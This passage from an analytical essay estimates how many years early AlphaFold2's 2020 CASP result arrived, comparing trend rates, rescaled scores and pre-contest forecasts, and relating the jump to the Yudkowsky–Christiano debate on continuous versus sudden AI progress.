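AlQuraishi suggests a technical reason for the near-doubling. Xu's group had moved from predicting contacts to predicting distances, which carry more information, but used a simple procedure to turn them into a structure. Zhang's group had a sophisticated folding program but still used contacts. AlphaFold combined both advantages by predicting a range of likely distances for each pair of residues and using all of that information to build the structure. AlQuraishi thinks the field might not have combined the two until CASP14 without DeepMind.

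As AlQuraishi warned, the unit rests on only a few rounds, and it averages one round with almost no gain and another with a large one. If CASP11's small gain counts as zero and the ten years before CASP10 count as completely flat, the same 2018 result gives very different answers:

| Earlier period used for the rate | Gain per round, in AlQuraishi's units | AlphaFold's 2018 gain, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
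| CASP11 to CASP12 | 2 | 0.9 |
| CASP10 to CASP12 | 1 | 1.8 |
| CASP5 to CASP12 | about 0.3 | about 6 |

The first row fits AlQuraishi's remark that the CASP12 advance was about as large in points as AlphaFold's, though it made few if any headlines. couteiral's essay goes further, claiming that AlphaFold advanced template-free prediction more in one round than the field had in a decade. This is slightly too strong on AlQuraishi's series, because the field had gained two units between 2012 and 2016. It fits DeepMind's series better, where the median rose by nearly 20 points in 2018 after ten years at about 40 or below.

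Chance differences between targets add more uncertainty. The average gain per round from CASP10 to CASP12 is the CASP12 score minus the CASP10 score, divided by two. The CASP11 score cancels out, so the average depends on only two sets of proteins. If each set has 25 targets and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, each round's mean has a standard error of 3 points, and the average gain per round has a standard error of about 2.1 points.

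CASP reports a gain of 12.8 points in 2018 for the best free-modelling models. If AlphaFold's own gain was similar, one of AlQuraishi's units is about 7 points. With the assumed spread, the 95% range for that unit would be about 3 to 11 points. A gain of 12.8 points would then equal about 1.1 to 4.3 rounds of progress, even if the 2018 score were exact.

AlQuraishi's choice of leading groups may also have made the unit slightly too large. He used the assessors' ranking formula, and at CASP10 the top group by that formula did not have the highest mean GDT_TS. Using the highest mean for CASP10 would reduce the gain between CASP10 and CASP12 and put AlphaFold's advance somewhat above 1.8.

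### How accurate predictions were on hard targets in 2018

The starting point for AlphaFold2's jump is also uncertain. Published figures for hard targets in 2018 range from just under 60 to 70:

| GDT_TS | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 60 | Median of the best team on free-modelling targets | DeepMind's series, as reported by Dynamically Typed |
| Just above 60 | Trend line for the best models from any group, at the hardest end | Kryshtafovych and colleagues |
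| 62 | Mean of the top models on difficult targets | Kinch and colleagues |
| 65.7 | Mean of the best models from any group on free-modelling targets | CASP |
| 70 | Mean for AlphaFold on "very difficult" targets | Pereira and colleagues |

Some of this spread is expected because some figures are means and others are medians, and some cover a single group while others cover the best models from any group.

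The figure of 70 is harder to explain. CASP's 65.7 is the average for the best models from all groups, including AlphaFold, so AlphaFold's own average on the same targets cannot be higher. Either the 70 covers an easier set of targets, or one of the figures is wrong. Pereira and colleagues give the 70 in their introduction without specifying which targets count as very difficult, so it is the weakest baseline of the five.

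Starting from just under 60 instead of 70 adds more than ten points to AlphaFold2's gain. The starting figure should measure the same thing as the 2020 score. AlphaFold2's free-modelling median of 87.0 is best compared with the 2018 median from DeepMind's series, because both are the leading team's medians on the same class of target. CASP's 65.7 should be compared with the mean of the best models from any group in 2020.

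The level in 2016 is equally unclear, which makes the size of the 2018 advance uncertain. CASP gives a mean of 52.9 for the best free-modelling models of 2016, so the rise to 65.7 in 2018 is a gain of 12.8 points. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* uses the trend lines and reports a rise from around 40 to over 60, or about 20 points. The hard end of a trend line describes the proteins on which older methods did worst, so it starts lower than an average over the whole class and has more room to rise.

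All of these figures use GDT_TS. AlQuraishi also plotted the leading groups' scores on the stricter GDT_HA. Those scores showed a similar upward trend but were still much further from a solution.

### Why scores from different rounds are hard to compare

Target difficulty changes from round to round. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* found that the template-based targets were somewhat easier in 2018 than in 2016, with closer templates that covered more of each protein. Raw averages for these targets therefore tend to overstate the progress between those two rounds.

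Other changes may have made the later targets harder. Targets have tended to be substantially larger since CASP11, and some came from very large assemblies in which neighbouring parts influence a domain's shape. If these changes did make the targets harder, the scores from 2014 to 2018 understate how much the methods had improved.

The trend lines plot scores against target difficulty, which corrects for some of this but misses some kinds of difficulty. For example, the 2018 target T0999-D2 belongs to a family of proteins that change shape considerably when they bind another molecule. Good templates existed for both shapes, so a model's score depended mainly on which template the entrant chose.

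The difficulty classes have also changed. CASP had two classes for targets with templates until the organisers merged them in 2006. Free modelling kept its definition that year, but whether a target belonged to it depended partly on how well the entrants predicted that target, as it did in 2020.

Growing databases can raise scores even if nobody improves a method, because a larger structure archive provides more templates and more sequences make co-evolution easier to detect. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* reports that the main archive of protein structures was doubling every three to four years around 2000, and about every seven years by 2019. Genome databases were doubling about every seven months, or growing roughly elevenfold between two CASP rounds.

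For a biologist who needs a structure, a gain in accuracy from a larger database is as useful as one from a better program. But someone measuring how quickly researchers were inventing better methods would want to remove the databases' contribution, and neither DeepMind's series nor AlQuraishi's does so.

One way to check for changes in target difficulty and databases is to follow a method that stays nearly the same. Yuan and colleagues did this for the 2022 and 2024 rounds with ColabFold, the public server based on AlphaFold2. ColabFold's average GDT_HA rose from 64.7 to 72.2, although its developers had only updated its databases and moved to newer versions of AlphaFold2's trained networks. The highest average rose from 71.6 to 77.4, but the leading entry's advantage over ColabFold shrank from 6.9 points to 5.2, so the 5.8-point gain was not good evidence of better methods. Similar changes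 in targets or databases could explain some of the smaller score changes between earlier rounds.

There are also few hard targets, and Moult and colleagues warned in 2007 that this made small improvements difficult to detect. With the same assumed spread and 25 targets per round, the difference between two rounds has a 95% margin of about ±8 points. The margin is wider when several domains come from one protein. The 12.8-point gain of 2018 is larger than the 8-point margin, but a true gain of five points could easily go undetected.

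## Converting the jump into years of earlier progress

A gain of 28 points means little to a reader who doesn't know how quickly the score used to rise, so people often describe AlphaFold2's jump in years. The conversion takes one division:

years of earlier progress = gain in points ÷ earlier gain per year

If a score had been rising by 4 points a year and then rose by 28, the gain would equal seven years of earlier progress. But CASP14 came two years after CASP13, and the old trend would have produced two years of progress anyway, so the result would have arrived five years early. Both figures are valid, but people who quote them without saying which they mean can seem to disagree when they don't. Below, "years of progress" is the figure before subtracting the two years between contests, and "years early" is the figure after.

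The estimated number of years depends far more on the earlier rate of progress than on the size of the jump. Halving the rate doubles the estimate. Sources broadly agree on how much the best scores rose between 2018 and 2020, but the earlier rate could be anywhere from zero to more than nine points a year, depending on which years are included.

### AI Impacts' method

The research group AI Impacts has made the most systematic use of this calculation. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applies it to 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from bridge spans to chess programs, to learn how often progress comes in sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure, which has four main steps:

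1. Choose a measure and collect the best result known at each date.
2. Decide which earlier period represents the trend, and whether progress over that period was linear or exponential.
3. Calculate the average rate between the first and last points of that period.
4. Divide the new gain by that rate, then subtract the years that have passed since the previous result.

In the group's example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years.

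AI Impacts calls a jump of at least 10 years "substantial" and one of at least 100 years "large". It also judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning it clearly departs from an established trend. When the earlier data are sparse or erratic, a new point off the trend line is unsurprising, however many years of progress it equals.

The second step leaves the most room for judgement. The period must run up to the result just before the jump, so for AlphaFold2 it has to include 2018, but it need not go back to the first result. If progress has recently sped up, the researchers start a new trend, but only after two fast improvements in a row, because one might be a fluke.

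The assumed shape of the trend can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was far larger than any ship before it. AI Impacts puts it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

AI Impacts does not seem to have applied this procedure to AlphaFold2. It updated its investigation in March 2021, about three months after the CASP14 results, without changing the headline counts of discontinuities. None of the case studies in its online index concerns protein structure.

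The closest comparison among them is AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every earlier entry had mislabelled at least 25%. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, this jump equalled only three to six years of earlier progress, depending on how the error is scaled. The contest had been running for just two years before AlexNet, so the trend rested on very little data. CASP has a much longer record, but its period of rapid progress on hard targets is also short.

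### The gain and the possible rates

Hard targets are the best place to apply the formula, because most of the improvement happened there and DeepMind's series covers them from 2006. AlphaFold2's median on free-modelling targets was 87.0. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) puts the best result of 2018 at under 60 and that of 2016 at around 40. *The AlphaFold revolution in Structural Biology*, by tienmphan, gives AlphaFold's 2018 median more exactly as 58.9, which makes the gain 28.1 points.

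The same gain gives very different answers at different rates:

| Earlier period | Points per year | Years of progress | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2016 | about 0 | no usable answer | no usable answer |
| 1994 to 2016 | 0.9 | 31 | 29 |
| 2006 to 2018 | 1.6 | 18 | 16 |
| CASP10 to CASP12 (2012 to 2016) | 3.6 to 5.0 | 5.6 to 7.9 | 3.6 to 5.9 |
| CASP10 to CASP13 (2012 to 2018) | 4.5 to 6.3 | 4.4 to 6.2 | 2.4 to 4.2 |
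| 2016 to 2018 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The rates come from several sources, and some are rough. The table's 1994 score is an assumed 20, the level of a random prediction, because template-free predictions at CASP1 were essentially random. Scores took 22 years to rise from there to about 40.

The lower rate for CASP10 to CASP12 is the previous section's estimate of about 7 points per round, based on AlQuraishi's ratio of 1.8 between AlphaFold's 2018 gain and the average round's gain. The blog post *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018) describes a larger rise in 2018, from 40 to about 58. Dividing that rise by 1.8 gives an average of about 10 points per round.

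The smaller per-round figure is more believable, because two rounds of 10-point gains would mean that the leading groups scored about 20 in 2012, no better than random. AlphaFold2's gain was therefore probably closer to eight years of progress at the CASP10 to CASP12 rate than to six.

Chance variation between targets widens this range. The smaller figure has an estimated 95% range of about 3 to 11 points per round (see the previous section), which would make AlphaFold2's gain equal to anywhere from 5 to 19 years of progress. The range in years extends much further upwards than downwards because converting the gain to years means dividing by the uncertain rate.

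Means give a slightly smaller jump than medians. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, a paper on DeepMind's 2018 system, reports an average GDT_TS of 61.4 in the free-modelling ranking. AlphaFold2's first models averaged 84.6 on the difficult units of 2020, 23.2 points higher. At the CASP10 to CASP12 rate, that is 4.6 to 6.5 years of progress, about a year less than the medians give. AlQuraishi's series also uses means, so means are the more consistent choice here. Correcting for the harder targets of 2020 would raise the estimate, by about 0.6 to 0.8 years if they lowered the older methods' scores by three points.

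If the earlier rate stops in 2016 and the gain starts in 2018, as it does in the table, the large advance between those years is left out of both. Measuring how far DeepMind's two systems together outran the earlier trend means starting the gain in 2016 as well. The median rose by about 47 points between 2016 and 2020, which is 9 to 13 years of progress at the CASP10 to CASP12 rate. Since the rise took four years, it came 5 to 9 years early, but part of that lead is due to AlphaFold2's predecessor and to whatever the rest of the field contributed by 2018.

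AI Impacts' rule about fast steps gives different answers for the two data series. DeepMind's series shows one fast step before AlphaFold2, in 2018, so the rule treats the whole period from 2006 as one trend, which makes the jump 16 years early. AlQuraishi's series shows two, in 2016 and 2018, so the rule would start a new trend, and AlphaFold2 would be only one to four years early. Both series follow the leading groups on free-modelling targets and differ mainly in whether CASP12 (2016) looks like part of the flat period or the start of the climb.

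The figures for all targets are even less reliable. The unconfirmed medians from Guinness World Records rise by only 0.6 points a year between 1994 and 2016. Guinness credits AlphaFold with raising the winning score by more than 10% in 2018, from about 60 to at least 66. At the earlier rate, the further rise to AlphaFold2's 92.4 would have taken up to 45 years, but that rate is an average over a period that includes more than a decade of stagnation.

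### When the earlier rate is close to zero

The formula doesn't give a meaningful result when the rate of progress is close to zero, as it was from 2006 to 2016, the last full decade before DeepMind entered CASP. The leading median was about 40 in 2016 and had never been much higher.

Suppose the median was exactly 40 in 2016. Small differences in the 2006 value then change the answer beyond recognition:

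| Assumed median in 2006 | Points per year | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.0 | 28 |
| 35 | 0.5 | 56 |
| 38 | 0.2 | 140 |
| 40 | 0 | undefined |
| 42 | −0.2 | −140 |

An easier set of proteins in one round could well move the median by a few points, so the data are not enough to distinguish these rows. Our World in Data's traced values don't help either, because chance differences between the two sets of targets would remain even if the tracing were perfect.

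A negative answer such as −140 years is meaningless, because AlphaFold2 did not set the field back. AI Impacts avoids negative rates by tracking the best result to date, which can never fall. That would not help if the record stayed flat, because the rate would be zero and the answer infinite.

The field was making progress in those years. Researchers were learning to extract contacts from co-evolving residues, and the databases this required were growing, though neither had yet done much for the median on the hardest proteins. An infinite answer would apply only to a field making no progress, which would never have reached 87. A claim that AlphaFold2 was worth a century of work would also ignore this preparation.

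### How long the other groups would have needed

A second estimate uses the rate at which the rest of the field was improving. In Kinch and colleagues' averages for difficult targets, the best models available without AlphaFold2 improved from 62 in 2018 to 66.5 in 2020, or 2.25 points a year. At that pace, the other groups would have needed about eight years to close the 18.1-point gap to AlphaFold2's 84.6.

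Both scores date from 2020, so this time there are no years to subtract. The eight years already measure how early AlphaFold2 was, and correspond to about ten years of progress since 2018.

The lead is reliable because everyone predicted the same proteins. The rate is much less certain because it comes from two rounds with different targets. If scores vary between targets by a standard deviation of 15 points, as the previous section assumed, and each round has about 40 difficult targets, the 95% margin on the 4.5-point gain is about ±6.5 points. The true gain could have been 11 points, which would make the lead worth 3.3 years, or zero, which would put no upper limit on the number of years.

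Target difficulty is one known source of error. If the harder proteins of 2020 lowered scores by three points, the other groups really improved by 7.5 points, and AlphaFold2's lead shrinks to 4.8 years.

The 2018 baseline includes AlphaFold, so a fair baseline for its rivals would be somewhat below 62. tienmphan gives AlphaFold's competitors a median of 52.5 that year, 6.4 points below AlphaFold's. Subtracting all 6.4 points from the baseline would raise the rivals' gain to 10.9 points and cut the lead to 3.3 years. That is too large a correction, because the baseline combines the best models from many groups and so falls less when one group is removed.

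On the other hand, 62 may be too low. AlphaFold alone averaged 61.4, and pooling the best models from every group should have added more than 0.6 points, since tienmphan credits AlphaFold with only 25 of the 43 best predictions. CASP's own average for the best free-modelling models of 2018 is 65.7. If the rivals started from there, they gained only 0.8 points in two years, and AlphaFold2's lead becomes 45 years. However, the two averages cover different classes of target, and such slow progress is hard to reconcile with the trend lines or with Kryshtafovych and colleagues' finding that the other groups "advanced substantially".

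Eight years is therefore a mid-range estimate. At the faster CASP10 to CASP12 rate, the same 18.1 points would equal 3.6 to 5.1 years of progress.

The conversion can be checked against one past case. By AlQuraishi's measure, AlphaFold finished 0.8 rounds, or about 1.6 years, ahead of the runner-up in 2018. Other groups had overtaken it by the next round, two years later, so the estimate was about right. This is a weak test, though, because those groups could build on DeepMind's ideas.

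No such check is possible for AlphaFold2. DeepMind released its code in 2021, and other entrants could build on it by the next CASP, so there is no way to know when the field would have reached 84.6 without it.

### What happens if the scores are rescaled

So far, every point has counted the same. AI Impacts argued against this for AlexNet because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. It therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate and with its reciprocal. AlexNet's jump equalled three years of earlier progress on the plain scale, four with the logarithm and six with the reciprocal.

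The same method applies to the comparison between AlphaFold2 and its rivals. The remaining error, meaning the distance from a perfect score of 100, was 38 points for the best models of 2018, 33.5 for the rivals of 2020, and 15.4 for AlphaFold2. Compared with the best models of 2018, the rivals cut the error by a factor of 1.13, while AlphaFold2 cut it by a factor of 2.5.

On a logarithmic scale, changes by the same factor count as equal progress. The rivals' progress over two years was ln(38 ÷ 33.5), or 0.126, which is 0.063 per year. AlphaFold2's lead over them was ln(33.5 ÷ 15.4), or 0.777. Dividing the lead by the yearly rate gives 12.3 years, compared with eight on a linear scale.

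Log-odds are another common choice for scores that run from 0 to 100. They use the logarithm of the score divided by the remaining error, which stretches both ends of the scale and leaves the middle almost unchanged. The table compares these options and also shows what happens if the highest achievable score is below 100:

| Scale | Rivals' gain, 2018 to 2020 | AlphaFold2's lead in 2020 | Years early |
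|---|---|---|---|
| GDT_TS points | 4.5 | 18.1 | 8.0 |
| Log-odds | 0.196 | 1.018 | 10.4 |
| Log of remaining error, limit 100 | 0.126 | 0.777 | 12.3 |
| Log of remaining error, limit 95 | 0.147 | 1.008 | 13.8 |
| Log of remaining error, limit 90 | 0.175 | 1.471 | 16.8 |
| Reciprocal of remaining error | 0.0035 | 0.0351 | 20 |

Every rescaling makes the jump larger, because each one gives more weight to points higher on the scale, where AlphaFold2 made its gain. The effect also appears in DeepMind's series. At the very fast 2016 to 2018 rate of progress, AlphaFold2's gain equals three years of progress when measured in points and six when measured on the logarithm of the remaining error.

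How much rescaling is justified depends on what a point of GDT_TS represents. ImageNet's error rate simply counts mistakes, but GDT_TS already behaves somewhat like a logarithmic scale because each of its distance cutoffs is double the one before. Taking the logarithm of the remaining GDT_TS error therefore partly counts the same difficulty twice.

The argument for rescaling is stronger near the top of the scale, where improvements below 1 Å don't raise the score and flaws in the experimental structures limit it. An essay on Metaculus, a forecasting website, observed after CASP14 that an improvement of this size could not happen again unless CASP changed how it measured performance. AlphaFold2's score of 84.6 on the difficult targets may understate how good it was.

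The jump probably equals between 8 years (plain scale) and 12 years (logarithmic scale) of earlier progress at the original rate. Correcting for the harder targets lowers these figures to 4.8 and 7.7 years. The last two rows of the table are harder to defend, because many models scored above the limit of 90, and the reciprocal scale gives enormous weight to the last few points, where experimental error has the most influence.

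### What forecasters expected

Using forecasts made before CASP14 avoids having to choose a rate of progress, because the forecasters had already weighed the flat decade against the recent gains. Comparing those forecasts with the result measures surprise directly, but only the forecasters' own surprise.

AlQuraishi published one such forecast in December 2018. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, he wrote that if the trend including AlphaFold continued, the mean GDT_TS on free-modelling targets would reach about 85 in two rounds, or by 2022. AlphaFold2 averaged 84.6 on the difficult targets in 2020, only two years ahead of this extrapolation.

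However, he saw "no real reason to believe that" the trend would continue, at least without new conceptual breakthroughs, and thought colleagues might have left the 2018 conference too optimistic. He pointed out that DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event, and that its excellent engineering might not produce the same benefit again. The date he actually expected was therefore probably later than 2022.

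In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he does recall expecting later dates, with a median score between 70 and 90 by 2022 and most targets above 90 only in the late 2020s. AlphaFold2 passed 90 on 63% of its units in 2020, about seven to nine years early by that standard.

He had also expected a median backbone RMSD of 4 Å by 2022, and thought the next best group in 2020 was roughly on track to reach it. AlphaFold2's median was 1.6 Å. He had not expected that until the end of the decade, and says he might even have called it impossible without simulating the molecule's physics.

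These longer estimates deserve less weight than the published one. AlQuraishi says he never wrote down the late-2020s date in 2018, and people who have just been astonished may remember their earlier expectations as more cautious than they were. But the estimates fit his account of hearing the news. When he learned that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he assumed a median of about 80, which would have been two years ahead of his schedule, but the actual median was 92.4. He compared the result to having the ImageNet accuracies of 2020 in 2012, which also implies about eight years.

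Forecasters on Metaculus were less surprised. From early 2019, they gave a probability of more than 80% to a breakthrough in protein structure prediction before 2031. Six CASP rounds were due from 2020 to 2030. If each had the same chance of producing the breakthrough, an overall probability of 80% implies about 23% per round, and the cumulative chance would pass 50% at the third round, in 2024. On that assumption, a breakthrough in 2020 came four years before the median date.

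AlphaFold2 did not technically count as the breakthrough because it fell short of the question's strict definition. The page for a different question that resolved in December 2022, Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), still lists the breakthrough question with a 99% chance instead of a result. The forecasters were therefore predicting something harder than what AlphaFold2 achieved and would presumably have expected a result like that sooner, so four years is an upper estimate under the equal-chance assumption.

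The crowd's confident forecasts can also be wrong. The same page shows a 90% forecast that an Alphabet company would win the main category at CASP15 in 2022, but none did.

| Forecast | Expected date | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of about 85 on hard targets, if the trend continued (AlQuraishi, 2018) | 2022 | 2 |
| Breakthrough on Metaculus, assuming equal chances per round | 2024 | up to 4 |
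| Most targets above 90 (AlQuraishi, recalled in 2020) | late 2020s | 7 to 9 |
| Median backbone RMSD of 1.6 Å (AlQuraishi, recalled in 2020) | about 2030 or later | 10 or more |

Innovation Growth Lab (2025) calls AlphaFold2's performance "unanticipated". That fits the date and accuracy of the result, but many people expected large progress within about a decade.

### Which range survives

Rates of progress that include the flat decade put AlphaFold2 between 16 and 29 years early, or give no usable number. The comparison with other groups, the forecasts and rates based on the years after 2012 mostly give between 2 and 12 years.

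The recent rates are the better guide to when someone else would have reached the same accuracy. By 2018, the field had co-evolution, deep learning and much larger sequence databases, and it had just had two strong rounds, so there was no reason to expect a return to the pace of 2008. But the 2016 to 2018 rate is based on one exceptional round, so the resulting estimate of one year early is too low.

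AlphaFold2 was therefore probably between 2 and 12 years early, so 4 to 14 years of progress came in two years. Most reasonable choices put it between 4 and 10 years early. The lower end is more certain than the upper, because a slightly slower rate of progress for the rival groups would raise the estimate well above 12 years.

Ramakrishnan's "decades" could still fairly describe what many biologists expected, particularly those who remembered the long standstill. But the jump in CASP scores equals decades of earlier progress only if the average rate includes the years when scores were flat.

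## Whether the jump was a discontinuity

AlphaFold2 probably arrived between two and twelve years early. Whether that makes it a discontinuity depends on both the evidence and the definition of "discontinuity", a word people use in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of the word

| Meaning | What would show it | Does CASP14 fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Break from the trend | A gain much larger than the earlier trend predicted for the same interval | Yes, if "much larger" means at least double and the trend covers more than one round |
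| Rise in the rate of progress | A steeper slope that lasts | Partly, but the bigger change of slope came before 2020 |
| Surprise | Well-informed people expected the result much later | Yes for many specialists, less so for forecasters |
| Threshold of usefulness | Predictions can do a job that earlier ones could not | Yes for some jobs |

A result can be a discontinuity in one sense but not another. For example, a score that rises by two points every year never breaks its trend, but in one of those years it passes the level a drug designer needs. A method that adds 20 points once and then improves at the old pace breaks the trend without permanently speeding up progress.

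On free-modelling targets, the highest median score hardly changed between 2006 and 2016. It rose by about 9.5 points a year until 2018, then by about 14 points a year until 2020, so most of the acceleration came with CASP13. Scores were close to their limit soon afterwards, so later rounds can't show whether the faster pace would have lasted.

CASP's organisers also described progress as a series of bursts. Their slides from the CASP14 conference, *Advancing solutions to the Protein Folding Problem*, include a page headed "Punctuated Equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology for long stable periods broken by short bursts of change. The page lists about ten steps, from the sequence searches of the 1990s to contact prediction and deep learning. It doesn't give their sizes, so it doesn't show that the last burst was larger than the others.

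Surprise at AlphaFold2's result is weak evidence of a discontinuity, because it depends on what people knew and believed beforehand. The same slides quote Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, as saying "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". AlQuraishi had raised his expectations after the 2018 round, but still wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid". Forecasters on Metaculus had thought a breakthrough likely by 2031, so they had less reason to be surprised.

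### The case for a break in the trend

Leading scores on free-modelling targets stayed near 40 for a decade, but this flat period had ended by 2016 or 2018, depending on the data series, before AlphaFold2 scored 87 in 2020. The flat period shows that progress sped up sharply at some point between 2014 and 2020, which is compatible with most of the change coming before AlphaFold2.

AlphaFold2 led the runner-up by a record 1.67 standard deviations, nearly twice the gap between Baker's laboratory and its closest comparable rival in 2000. Supporters of a break can also cite this margin, but it only measures the distance between two laboratories on one date. A laboratory that improves steadily, but faster than the others, will also build up a large lead.

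The lack of a close rival is better evidence because it rules out some simple explanations. All the groups predicted structures for the same proteins and could search the same public databases. If easier targets or more sequences had caused the jump, the other groups' scores should have jumped too. On difficult targets, their best models improved by only 4.5 points in two years and still averaged 18.1 points less than AlphaFold2's. The gain must have come mainly from DeepMind's design, engineering or computing power, though this doesn't show that it was sudden.

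The size of the discontinuity depends on the trend line. AlphaFold's free-modelling median in 2018 was 58.9. Adding two years of progress at the average pace from CASP10 to CASP12 predicts 66 to 69 for 2020, and AlphaFold2 scored 18 to 21 points higher. Given the spread between targets assumed earlier, chance could explain about nine of those points. The rest is too large to attribute to an easy set of proteins, especially since the 2020 targets were harder.

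### The case for fast but continuous progress

The case against a discontinuity is that contact prediction had already improved rapidly from 2014 to 2018, and the best scores on hard targets had begun to climb. The leading median rose from about 40 in 2016 to 58.9 in 2018. At the same rate, it would have reached about 78 in 2020, only nine points below AlphaFold2's 87. With the same assumed spread, the error on this extrapolation is about ±14 points, so the result is compatible with no break.

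But this trend rests on a single two-year interval, and any two points fit a line exactly. AlQuraishi's series supports the continuous view better because it contains two fast rounds in a row, with gains of roughly 14 and 13 points. Even in this series, which makes the jump look least unusual, AlphaFold2's average on difficult targets was 23 points above AlphaFold's 2018 average, nearly twice the gain of either previous round.

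The large gain of 2018 also came from DeepMind, so a smooth curve through 2018 and 2020 mostly shows the progress of one laboratory. The runner-up in 2018 improved on the previous round by only about half as much as AlphaFold did, and AlphaFold2's rivals were still far behind in 2020.

Those rivals improved, and they overtook AlphaFold within two years. Their progress accounts for 20% to 29% of the gain on difficult targets, depending on the correction for harder proteins. Part of the gain was therefore continuous, but at least 70% of it remains unexplained.

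On balance, the evidence favours a moderate break. AlphaFold2 gained at least twice what most reasonable trends predicted for two years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals 100. AlphaFold2's jump reaches ten years only if the trend includes much of the flat decade, and it is far below 100.

### What happened between the rounds

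CASP measures accuracy once every two years, so it can't tell a sudden step from rapid, steady improvement inside a laboratory. Several different histories would produce the same two scores:

- DeepMind's best system improved by about 1.2 points a month for 24 months.
- It stayed near 59 for most of that time, until one change to the design added more than 20 points.
- The new design began well below the old one, improved quickly and overtook it shortly before CASP14.

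The third history is plausible because AlphaFold2 was an entirely new design. In that case, the laboratory's best score would have stayed flat until the new system overtook the old one, even though the new one had been improving throughout.

DeepMind does not appear to have published a dated series of scores from those two years. Its announcement mentions one earlier success, a prediction of the coronavirus protein ORF3a in early 2020, which later experiments supported. This suggests that the system was already good some months before the contest, but one protein isn't enough to estimate its average accuracy.

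In their account of the contest, Jumper and colleagues report that the benefit of manual intervention shrank from 1.14 points to 0.01 in the final months, once DeepMind had retrained the system. The automatic system must therefore have improved by about 1.13 points on these targets in roughly three months or less.

Progress came in small steps at that stage, but the estimate does not represent the whole two years, because the system was already close to the ceiling and the team had seen which CASP targets gave it trouble. The larger gains came earlier, and their timing is unknown.

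The jump was abrupt in any case for anyone outside DeepMind, because other groups could compare their methods with AlphaFold in 2018 and AlphaFold2 in 2020, but with nothing in between.

### Why AlphaFold2 entered the debate on AI progress

People who study the risks of advanced AI also disagree about whether progress will be gradual or sudden. If AI becomes powerful gradually, societies will see weaker versions first and have time to respond, but a jump may give them little warning. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed AlphaFold2 while debating *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay in which Paul Christiano had argued that change would be continuous, though eventually very fast.

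Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that inventions have precursors, but argues that a precursor with most of the technology may have hardly any of the effect, because the effect begins only when a system crosses some threshold. In his words, "AlphaFold presaged AlphaFold 2", but only "AlphaFold 2 is good enough to start replacing other ways of determining protein conformations". He did not think either system had changed the world much. He argued that designing a vaccine already takes very little time, and that regulation takes up most of the rest.

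AlQuraishi's description of the method partly supports this account. He lists four major pieces of AlphaFold2's design, and the two he ranks as most important both had precedents. One was to let the network work on the raw sequences of related proteins instead of a statistical summary of them, and simpler examples of this already existed. The other was end-to-end training, in which the whole system learns from errors in the final structure. AlQuraishi and another researcher, John Ingraham, had each developed a model trained this way, but neither model could compete with the leading methods, so their scores gave little hint of AlphaFold2's jump.

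Yudkowsky also considers refuted the expectation that someone else would have "a precursor 90% as good as AlphaFold 2" before DeepMind built it. CASP scores can roughly test whether such a precursor existed. On difficult targets, the best models from all groups in 2018 averaged 62, or 73% of AlphaFold2's 84.6. The best rival models of 2020 averaged 66.5, or 79%. If the scale starts at 20, the score of a random prediction, these shares fall to 65% and 72%. Yudkowsky is therefore right about hard proteins, but a 90% precursor did exist for the easiest ones, on which the best models had already reached about 90 in 2018, compared with 95 in 2020.

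Christiano expects smooth trends where many people are working hard on something valuable, because they will already have found the easy improvements. When he, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion the following week, however, Christiano said that "you see big jumps in areas where few people work". He added that such areas are usually not very important, which is why few people work in them.

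Christiano's estimate for the board game Go shows how large a jump he was willing to accept under that exception. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their chances of beating one another. DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above a 2012 program, or 16 years of progress at that pace, which put it 11 years ahead of schedule. Adjusting for better hardware and inflated ratings reduced that lead to seven to nine years, though his overall best guess was about ten. He attributed the jump to the small earlier investment in computer Go.

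Most reasonable choices give four to ten years of progress for AlphaFold2, so ten years is at the upper end. The size of AlphaFold2's lead is therefore not a problem for Christiano's view by itself, but it becomes one if structure prediction was already a crowded field.

When Yudkowsky asked about AlphaFold2 directly, Christiano replied, "I have no idea what AlphaFold 2 is good for". He said he didn't know the size of the community either, and guessed that the system's value was "pretty small". This wasn't a considered judgement of the case, so it would be a mistake to cite him as having explained it.

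### Was structure prediction thinly staffed?

The jump was not a discontinuity when judged by the number of laboratories involved. CASP14 drew 97 research groups from 19 countries. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues write that the folding problem had remained "elusive for half a century, despite sustained efforts".

Demand for structures was also strong. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) puts the cost of determining one experimentally at roughly $100,000 to $300,000. Even large programmes designed to cut costs spent at least $66,000 per structure. At $66,000 each, the 170,000 structures known in 2020 would have cost about $11 billion. This estimate is rough, since many entries are repeat studies of the same protein and may have cost less, but the spending was large enough to show that the underlying problem was important.

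However, the number of groups doesn't show how much effort each could make. Many CASP groups were academic laboratories, while DeepMind could put a large engineering team and far more computing power behind a single system. Yudkowsky's own explanation is that "Deepmind alone actually knows how to combine that stuff". Reliable totals for each side's researchers and spending would settle much of this question.

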